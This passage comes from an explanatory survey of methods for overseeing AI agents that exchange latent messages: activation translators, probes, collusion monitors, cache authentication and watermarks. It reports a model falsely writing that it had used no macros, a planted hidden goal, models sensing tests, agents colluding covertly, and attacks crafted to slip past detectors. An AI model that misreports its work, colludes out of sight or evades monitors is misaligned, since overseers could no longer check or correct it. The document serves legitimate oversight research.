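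Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, adding classification questions and the prediction of nearby text. They call the result an activation oracle. In one test, they applied the oracle to a model separately trained to play the word game Taboo by giving hints about the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

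A question can also lead an oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and one narrow set of questions. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction.

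### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Training on questions requires examples with known answers, which are scarce for a model's motives or suspicions. *Natural language autoencoders* describes how Anthropic avoids this problem by training a second copy of the model to reconstruct the activation from a description of it. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain a lot of information about the activation.

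Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the Anthropic team that developed the method, published it in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently arrived at a very similar one. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
- The reconstructor, which keeps only the lower layers, reads those passages and produces a vector. It never sees the original activation.

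Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a choice of words, and it gets a higher reward when ĥ is closer to h.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

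That objective does not require readable English. When the team started from untrained copies, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is asked to imagine what a language model would attend to at a given point in a text. This stage alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in this first stage.

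The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position becomes impractical after roughly 10,000 tokens of transcript. Describing every position of a 500-token latent message at just one layer would give an auditor about 250,000 tokens to read.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce computation by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This helped them find invented facts, because signs of invention were spread over the whole passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

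### Hidden goals, unspoken suspicions and latent knowledge

Anthropic's best demonstration involves a hidden goal that its researchers planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

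An AI auditor then had to find the root cause of the odd behaviour. With an autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a fixed set of learned features, did not reliably help.

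The verbalizer's training text did not mention the Oxford study, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it started with what that model had learned. Some of the telling phrases might have come from the verbalizer's own weights and not from the activation. This hardly matters for the audit, since either source is evidence of the planted goal, but it would matter to someone trying to find out whether the model was using that knowledge while it wrote the recipe.

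The result also depended on the layer. The text from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way up the model mentioned particular biases but not the idea of reward-model bias, so an auditor who read only that layer would have missed the cause of those biases.

Anthropic has also used autoencoders to audit models before release. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had not written anything about doing so. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian. This led the team to find faulty training examples that paired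 translated questions with untranslated answers, which confirmed what the descriptions had suggested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they described 50 randomly chosen activations and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This happened in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test in writing. The method can miss suspicions. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's text did.

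Bazzani and Mossing studied knowledge that a model has but does not report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked about the blogger's age group, the book's period and the essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The activations contained clues that the model did not use when asked directly.

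Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An overseer with access to a stronger model may therefore gain little from translating a weaker model's activations, as long as there is text to read. Translation matters more when the model being studied is the strongest available, or when it received vectors and no text exists.

### Decoding latent reasoning

The logit lens can often recover something like the written steps that a model's reasoning vectors replace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and a similar design called CODI in two small models, with 124 million and about 1 billion parameters, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* In one problem, a woman takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The top-ranked tokens for successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70,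 which are the two products and the correct total.

To test this on many problems, the researchers searched the ten most likely tokens at each vector for the numbers in a correct worked solution, appearing in a possible order. Numbers from the question could fill any gaps. When a model answered correctly, they found a complete solution 93 percent of the time for the smaller Coconut model and 65 to 71 percent of the time for the other three. When a model answered wrongly, they still found one 24 to 36 percent of the time. They found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8 percent of the time, so chance alone does not explain the matches.

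An overseer usually does not have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that proposes steps and tests them by changing the question. If a vector seems to contain 10 × 3 = 30, changing 10 minutes to 12 should turn the 30 into 36. They ran three such tests per step. When they required all three to succeed, they verified a full chain for 67 percent of the smaller Coconut model's correct answers. Requiring only one success raised that to 93 percent. The method recovered far fewer chains from wrong answers, where an overseer would need them most.

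The steps may be readable largely because of how these models were trained. Coconut's training replaces the steps of written solutions with vectors, one step at a time. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps. A model that learned latent reasoning from the start, without written solutions, might use vectors that the logit lens cannot decode.

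None of this shows that the decoded steps cause the answer, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. The vectors change with the question, but the model may reach its answer by another route, since it can still attend to the question directly. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without latent steps. The researchers also trained models to answer both with and without latent steps, so that both modes learned from the same data. Using the steps changed accuracy on arithmetic by between −2.4 and +5.9 percentage points.

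In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered the vectors directly. Deleting all of them changed 10.7 percent of answers. Moving the whole sequence from one problem into another changed 2.5 percent, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95 percent. They conclude that the vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps, and point out that small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed 21.5 to 24.1 percent of answers. These edits show that the model responds to the vectors, but they don't show that the vectors' normal contents determine the answer.

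A more direct test would change the 30 in the crossword problem's vector to 20, without changing the question, and see whether the answer fell from 70 to 60. Until such tests succeed across many problems, an overseer should treat decoded steps as a guess about how the model worked. In the models studied so far, most answers stay the same when the vectors are removed, so even an accurate decoding may describe a calculation that did not affect the answer.

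### What good reconstruction can hide

The translations often include made-up claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's finding that, for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28 percent of claims about people or things in the text and 24 percent of claims about details were. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

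Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations should discourage it from inventing claims, since false statements should make the activation harder to rebuild. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used false descriptions written by Claude for the first stage of training, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. The autoencoder's fraction of variance explained reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal first stage, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even after a normal first stage, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning.

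The reconstructor may get most of its information from a small part of each description. The last passage usually quotes the final word of the text correctly, even when the rest is invented, and an autoencoder trained on that passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When the researchers made every description end with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 training steps. But training can keep false text if it helps the reconstructor.

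Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. The verbalizer and the reconstructor play a signalling game. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "punished" where an English speaker would write "rewarded", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a human reader learns the opposite of the truth. This is also why all six codes in the animal game earned the same reward.

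Anthropic's team looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on ordinary meaning. Denamganaï tested two open autoencoders by having a reconstructor from a different model family read their descriptions, and found signs of a private convention in one of them. The convention did not explain why readers of either autoencoder's descriptions had trouble telling true accounts from false ones.

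More training on reconstruction does not reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing ran 500 rounds of it, and scores on all their tests improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model judged the descriptions, rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could also score only claims it could check, which excludes most claims about a model's motives.

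### Testing translations against known facts

A better test is whether someone who reads a description can tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï took conversations between people and a model, wrote a short true account of each, and made false versions by changing one or two claims. A monitor then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Denamganaï measured how much the ranking improved when the evidence came from the right conversation instead of a different one, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the ranking scores 0.50 with descriptions from the wrong conversation and 0.56 with descriptions from the right one, and a perfect score is 1, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.50, or 12 percent.

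The autoencoder's descriptions convey the subject of a conversation well but its details poorly. A language model reading them gained 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the transcript. The logit lens gave a gain of at most 7 percent. An activation oracle's answers gave 19 percent, though the oracle received only a general request and might do better with a specific question. For Qwen, monitors did much better at identifying which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58 to 74 percent.

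A translator may also get checkable facts right by working them out from the context. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used in earlier research, a model did as well with the original text as with the activations. Success on such tasks cannot show that a translator reads the activations. A fair test needs a fact that the activation contains and the text does not reveal, such as the secret word in Taboo or the cause of a particular answer.

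The results are poor for identifying what caused a model's answer. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer, and checked by running the model again without the hint. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, could detect the hint's influence from the activation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, so in this case, at least, they left out information that the activation contained.

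*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour by asking an AI to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's response. Three tools that read activations, including autoencoders, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6 percent of the time. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped find goals planted by narrow training, so they seem better at revealing what a model has learned than why it gave a particular response.

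### Editing a description and watching the model

Researchers can test whether a description refers to something that affects behaviour by editing the description and changing the model's activation accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that the model already planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or a word that fitted the new rhyme.

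However, the difference between the vectors contains the idea of a mouse, so it might have pushed the model towards that word even if the model had no plan to change. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference between the vectors to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number.

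In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state influenced the choice but argue that it need not be a belief about rewards. It could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would affect all of these in the same way. They object similarly to the evidence on test awareness. Descriptions mentioned tests less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would also have changed.

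The objection matters because an overseer would treat a model that plans to behave well only when watched differently from one that only recognises the format of an exam question. Further interventions, such as making a real user's request look artificial, could distinguish between some of these readings. They can't test every phrase in a description, and a failed edit is hard to interpret. When Anthropic's team replaced the whole activation in Opus 4.6 with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. The description might have been wrong, the reconstruction too rough, or the plan stored at another layer.

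### From one model's activations to messages between agents

Andreas and colleagues tested their method on real messages between agents, but these were vectors of 64 numbers from small networks that played simple games. The experiments described here with the logit lens, activation oracles and autoencoders all used activations inside one model, so their results may not hold for latent messages in systems such as LatentMAS.

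Copies of the same model are the easiest case, because a translator trained on the sender also fits the receiver. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained for one model still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in fraction of variance explained (FVE). Translating activations across model families is harder. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested whether one company's model could describe the activations of another's, and concluded that the approach needs more work.

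The format of the message is another obstacle. Autoencoders are trained on the hidden states a model produces while reading text, but a latent message may consist of keys and values, or of hidden states from a long run of latent steps. A translator might give a fluent but wrong description of these unfamiliar vectors. Training could also give a vector a new meaning that only the agents share, and a translator that had only seen the original model would still report the old one.

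Researchers could test this with the made-up facts that Cheng, Das and Ramnath used in their audit of LatentMAS. The audit established that the sender's cache contained those facts, and no translator could guess them. If a translator given the same cache reported something else, an overseer would know that it had missed or invented content. Passing the test would show that a translator can recover a stated fact, which is easier than recovering the sender's reason for sending it.

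## Checking a message without translating it

An overseer can learn useful things about a vector message without translating it. A small classifier can check it for one worrying property, an experiment can show whether it changed the receiver's behaviour, and a digital signature can show whether anyone altered it in transit. These checks give narrower answers than a translation would, but the answers are easier to test against known cases.

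### Probes

A probe answers one yes-or-no question about an activation. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that an agent disbelieves the arrival time it is passing on, and the activation has only two numbers, 2 and 1. With weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is still tiny compared with the computation the model used to produce them.

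Researchers set the probe's weights by training it on labelled examples. Security experts labelled many of the requests used in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Labels for deception are scarcer, so researchers often give a model contrasting instructions, such as to be honest in one run and dishonest in another, and train the probe to distinguish the runs.

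Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that this choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in how well their deception probes worked. Two deception probes can therefore behave quite differently.

A probe produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Natarajan and colleagues found that one general deception probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain relied on choosing the probes after seeing the results, though tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable when the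 type of deception is known in advance.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, tested a probe for falsified claims on transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 percent of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. An overseer who checks large numbers of messages can't tolerate many false alarms, so the last figure is the most relevant.

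*AgentDecept* ran Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. This is convenient for checking agents whose activations are unavailable, but it requires a transcript, which a latent message doesn't have.

### Why probes fail on new kinds of message

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not separate the cases it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short requests and conversations, because training on long ones as well cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden among large amounts of program code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares probes that combine the scores of individual tokens in three different ways, along with a language model that reads the request. All figures are percentages.

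| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 44.0 |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

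Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 and 900,000 ordinary tokens score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then any of the 900,000 ordinary tokens can set off a false alarm. Averaging over short windows was a good compromise for long prompts, but it missed many attacks that a model had rewritten as stories.

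Latent messages are likely to cause similar trouble, since caches grow as they pass along a chain of agents. Kramár and colleagues at Google passed uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model that read the request, and this combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone. Latent messages lack this backup because they contain no text for a language model to read.

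Researchers can make probes somewhat less sensitive to such changes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes prompting a model to play harmful and harmless characters, finding the main directions in which their activations differed, and training probes only on those directions. Across ten datasets, these probes worked better on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the full activations. Someone still has to choose which harmful characters to include.

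### Splitting an activation into features

A probe can only answer a question that someone thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder tries to list what an activation contains without being given a question. It rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a long learned list. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, use this version:

z = TopK(ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)), x̂ = W_d z + b_d

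The first formula computes a score for every feature from the activation x. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the highest ones, 16 in this case. The second formula adds up the patterns for those 16 features to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise the average squared error, ‖x − x̂‖².

The limit on active features is meant to make each one specialise, so that it is easier to name. For a message about the train, the active features might include one for clock times, one for railways and one for the result of an addition. People or AI programs name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

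The training objective does not reward features for matching human concepts. Training may split one concept across several features, or produce a feature that does not activate in some of the cases its name covers. A rare concept may get no feature, because leaving it out barely changes the average error. This is a serious weakness if the overseer is looking for rare misconduct. With latent messages, there may also be no text to use in naming a feature.

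Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in Anthropic's hidden-goal audit, and Kaur and colleagues use one only to support alarms from other checks.

### Verifiable Latent Alignments

Verifiable Latent Alignments, a framework built by Kaur and colleagues, monitors hidden states that one agent sends another. For each message, it stores the sender's vector, a vector from the receiver and the receiver's next public action under one identifier, so an overseer can see which message came before which action.

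The monitor applies three checks. Its makers fit the first and third only to ordinary messages, so the monitor doesn't depend on examples of past attacks:

- **Anomaly.** How far do the message's numbers lie from their usual values in the same kind of task?
- **Influence.** Does the message push the receiver towards a harmful action?
- **Features.** Does the message activate features that are rare or absent in ordinary messages, or does the sparse autoencoder reconstruct it badly?

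The influence check compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible action with and without the message. It is a relative of the audit that gave LatentMAS agents mismatched caches, but it applies to a single decision. When lower values are more harmful, as with bids in a rigged auction, the score is

S = max(0, E_q[a] − E_p[a]) + 5 × KL(p‖q),

where a is the bid, p gives the probabilities with the message and q gives them without it. Suppose a bidder chooses between 10 and 20 credits. Without the message, each is equally likely, so the expected bid is 15. With it, the bidder offers 10 credits 90 percent of the time, and the expected bid falls to 11. The first term is 4, the divergence is about 0.37, and the total is about 5.8. The second term picks up changes that leave the average bid the same.

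The monitor applies the checks in order, and a message moves on to the next check only if it scores higher than 95 percent of ordinary messages. A strange message that changes nothing therefore ranks below a strange message that lowers the bid.

Kaur and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated auctions where some bidders belonged to a cartel instructed to keep prices down. They replaced the sender's normal message with a fixed vector, prepared in advance, that made the lowest bid more likely. They told the receiver to expect a private message and infer the sender's intent. With three of the four models tested, the share of very low bids rose by 56 to 63 percentage points. The fourth, Vicuna-7B, responded much less.

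The table gives the average AUROC for each check alone and for the full monitor.

| Sender and receiver | Anomaly | Influence | Features | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.993 |
| Different models | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.629 | 0.854 |

These averages include cases in which the cartel colluded openly in text, so they don't measure the detection of latent messages alone. A separate test with 25 to 100 bidders, all running Qwen3-0.6B, counted only latent collusion as positive. The full monitor scored between 0.917 and 1, but the influence check alone scored 1 in all eight settings. The other two checks scored between 0.5 and 0.67. This is partly because the anomaly check examines a message even if the system blocks its delivery, and the test counted blocked messages as negatives, although an overseer might well want to know about them.

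So the result depends mainly on the influence check, which compares the receiver's decision with a matching one made without the message. A platform that hosts the receiver could produce the second decision by running the receiver again, which takes extra compute. But useful messages also change decisions, so the overseer has to know in advance which changes are harmful. In an auction, a lower bid is an obvious sign of harm, but when one agent tells another how to fix a program, no single number shows whether the change is for the worse.

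The tests were also small and favourable to the monitor. The attack used one fixed vector, and even the largest auction produced only 20 messages between cartel members. The results are AUROCs, which don't show what share of attacks the monitor catches at a given false-alarm rate.

### Activations compared with transcripts

Kaur and colleagues did not run a transcript reader on the same auctions, so their study doesn't show how much the monitor adds. A transcript reader would have seen the bids in the public record, and a run of unusually low bids might have been enough to raise suspicion.

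A better comparison comes from agents that communicate in text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then used the probes, without retraining, on blackjack games in which players hid signals in their public messages to help each other count cards. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1 on each of four open models.

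AI monitors that read the transcripts could not tell the colluding games from the honest ones unless they were given examples of this type of code. When Claude Sonnet was instead given examples from the committee discussions, which the probes had been trained on, it detected 11 of 20 colluding games. In this case the activations clearly contained a signal that the transcript reader missed. But the agents' messages were still text, so the result doesn't show that probes would work on latent messages.

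The committee-trained probes transferred only partially to environments where collusion arose without instructions. In one such environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the transcripts would have revealed little. Researchers get reliable labels by telling agents to collude, but an overseer mostly needs to catch agents that collude without being told to. Rose and colleagues also cite later work by Das and co-authors, who told colluding agents about the monitoring. The probes still ranked the cases well, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

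Because collusion involves several agents, overseers must also choose how to combine their scores. Suppose honest agents usually score about 0.1. If one agent in a group of ten scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.1, the highest score stands out but the average, 0.185, does not. If all ten score 0.4, the average is four times its usual level, while a single score of 0.4 might pass as chance. Rose and colleagues found no method that was best across all the tasks they tried. This fits their theoretical analysis, in which the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

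An overseer who tests every message with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm will eventually accuse an honest team. Rose and colleagues describe a standard solution. For each message, the overseer calculates how many times more likely the probe's score would be if the agents were colluding than if they were honest, and multiplies these ratios together as messages arrive. If the team is honest, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.01, the overseer raises the alarm when the product reaches 100. Seven messages whose scores are each twice as likely under collusion would be enough, since 2⁷ is 128.

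This guarantee covers the whole run, however long it lasts. But it holds only if the overseer knows how honest teams' scores are distributed, and that distribution can change when the agents start a new kind of task.

### Whether the message arrived unaltered

A monitor's verdict is useful only if the receiver gets the same vectors the monitor examined. A reader might notice an altered sentence, but nobody would spot a change among the millions of numbers in a cache.

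Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied teams with one dishonest member. Each specialist held part of the evidence for a question and sent a coordinator both a short written statement, which an AI verifier could read, and its KV cache, which the verifier couldn't. With honest specialists, Qwen3-4B answered 32.3 percent of 65 questions correctly. When the researchers corrupted one specialist's cache in either of two simple ways, accuracy fell to zero, even though the written statement could still look plausible.

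They then tried several defences:

- **Reading the statements.** Removing specialists whose statements looked wrong raised accuracy to only 15.4 and 13.8 percent, because the damage was in the cache.
- **Checking size.** Both simple attacks made the numbers in the cache unusually large. A filter for this caught all 65 corrupted caches each time without rejecting an honest one, and accuracy recovered to 33.8 and 38.5 percent.
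- **Training a detector.** A learned detector caught none of the 65 corrupted caches when the attacker had designed the attack to avoid it.

The size filter also failed against a more capable attacker, because an attacker can design caches to avoid the features a detector treats as strange. When the attacker had full access to the model and kept the numbers at their normal size, the filter caught none of the 65 caches, and accuracy fell to 7.7 percent.

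A message authentication code is much harder to get around. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the cache and its description, which includes the sender's identity, the session, the model and the written statement. The checker repeats the calculation with the same key. If a single number has changed, the codes almost certainly won't match, and nobody can produce a valid new code without the key.

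This check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The researchers had kept descriptions of those caches but not their full contents, so the replay tested recorded identities rather than the caches themselves. In separate tests on actual caches, changing one value was enough to cause a rejection. When the team discarded the rejected cache and used the others, it answered 33.8 percent of the questions correctly. When it replaced the rejected cache with the specialist's written statement, it answered 18.5 percent correctly, although the two methods worked about equally well on a second set of questions.

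### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK* puts the proof of origin in the cache itself. At each layer, a secret key determines which 16 of the 128 numbers in each of the cache's key and value vectors to use. The software adds a small amount to some of those numbers and subtracts it from others. The secret key also determines this pattern, which differs for every head and token, so averaging many numbers does not reveal the mark to someone without the secret key.

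To check the mark, the software multiplies each number by its expected sign. A marked value with a plus sign contains +0.03, for example, and one with a minus sign contains −0.03, so after multiplication both contain +0.03. The original values now have effectively random signs and tend to cancel. After averaging across the heads, the score for a layer is

score = average of the aligned numbers / their root mean square.

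At layer 15, the original values vary by about 0.52. Averaging over eight heads reduces this to roughly 0.18, so the expected score is about 0.03/√(0.03² + 0.18²), or 0.16, which matches the measured result. Values in later layers are larger and would hide a mark of this size, so the software makes the mark five times stronger there. It makes the mark ten times weaker in the earliest layers, where a full-strength mark would be easy to find. The keys have large values throughout, so the software makes their mark ten times stronger at every layer.

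The overall score averages all the layers, with equal weight for the cache's keys and values. Across 1,500 messages between four agents, the lowest score with the right secret key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong one was 0.007. The threshold was 0.01, so the software accepted every genuine message and rejected every wrong secret key. In a test with shorter caches, two of 500 wrong secret keys passed. Adding the mark did not significantly change accuracy on four benchmarks.

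The watermark therefore shows reliably whether a cache came from someone with the key, but it is much less clear whether it detects tampering. *KVMARK* reports 100 percent detection under every tampering attack it tested, where "detection" means that the software still found the mark. Every altered cache scored above 0.01, the paper's threshold for counting a cache as verified.

| What happened to the cache | Overall score | Team's accuracy (%) |
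|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 | 92.4 |
| Harmless compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0 |
| Prepared attack on keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4 |
| Moderate noise added to the values | 0.291 | 0.0 |
| Strong noise added to keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0 |

A stricter threshold would not solve this. The prepared attack that ruins the team's answers lowers the score less than harmless compression does, so any threshold low enough to allow the compression also allows the attack.

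Scores for individual layers are more informative. When the researchers added noise to 17 of 36 layers, the average score fell in all 17 and stayed exactly the same in the other 19. But they compared each cache with its own clean copy and averaged over 500 questions, while a defender would have one cache and no clean copy. The researchers suggest comparing that cache's scores with typical values, but they did not test how well this works.

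The watermark is better at catching a whole cache that doesn't belong. An attacker could record a genuine message and resend it in answer to another question. With a fixed key, all 500 such messages passed. When the software derived the key partly from the question, only one did. The mark also stays in the cache as it passes along the chain, so a missing mark shows that an agent threw away its input. When the second agent did this, the check found the first agent's mark in only 3 of 500 cases, versus all 500 in a normal run.

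The check is currently slow. Marking a cache of 14 tokens took 224 milliseconds, and checking it took 154. Both times grow in proportion to length, so marking a 500-token message would take about 8 seconds, which would cancel the speed advantage of latent messages. According to the paper, better code should reduce these times substantially.

### Authentic messages can still do harm

Neither an authentication code nor a watermark shows whether a message is true or safe. A dishonest agent with its own key can send a harmful cache with a valid code. In one of Brito and Baquero's tests, the dishonest specialist argued for wrong answers without corrupting its cache, and the coordinator gave those answers to 27 of the 65 questions. *KVMARK* also can't catch an agent that reads its input, adds a valid mark and deliberately misleads the next agent.

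Authentication still helps an overseer who finds harm by other means, because it shows which agent sent the message. It also makes a probe's result evidence about what the receiver got.

### Private data in shared caches

A cache can also be authentic and well meant but reveal too much. An agent that has read a medical record may pass on traces of it to an agent that only needs an appointment time. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) calls a shared cache unsafe if a trained decoder can reconstruct the sender's private input from it.

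LCGuard trains a transformation that changes each cache before the agent sends it. Training alternates between two opponents. A decoder learns to recover the private input, and then the transformation learns to minimise

L_task − β × L_rec,

where L_task is the team's error on its task and L_rec is the decoder's error in recovering the private input. A larger β gives more weight to privacy.

In one test with four Qwen3-4B agents, the decoder's success rate was 87.1 percent with ordinary caches and 21.6 percent with LCGuard, while the agents' helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. With random noise instead of LCGuard, the decoder's success rate was 33.2 percent and the helpfulness score was 0.285. Training the agents to respect privacy in what they write and do left the decoder's success rate at 84.5 percent, because it didn't change what the caches contained.

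The transformation worked better when Asif and colleagues trained it against a decoder that could see every message in the team instead of one link at a time. Private data may be hard to recover from any single message but easier from several.

LCGuard reduced leaks in these tests but did not stop them. Larger decoders recovered more, with success rising from 28.5 percent for the weakest tested to 36.5 percent for the strongest, and a real attacker could build a stronger one. In another test, raising β from 0.25 to 2 cut the attack success rate from 32 to 19.5 percent but also reduced helpfulness from 0.73 to 0.535.

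Protecting privacy this way can also make oversight harder. A transformation that stops an attacker's decoder from recovering an agent's private input may also stop an overseer's probe or translator from finding it, even when that input explains the agent's behaviour. An overseer who needs the input would have to save the cache before the transformation and protect the saved copy.

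## Using constitutions to train models to communicate readably

Translators, probes and signatures deal with a message after an agent has produced it. Developers can also try to train models to communicate readably. Several companies now write a document, often called a constitution, that describes how they want their models to behave, and they use it to create and grade training data. A constitution can include a rule about readable messages as well as one about honesty.

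### From a written principle to a trained habit

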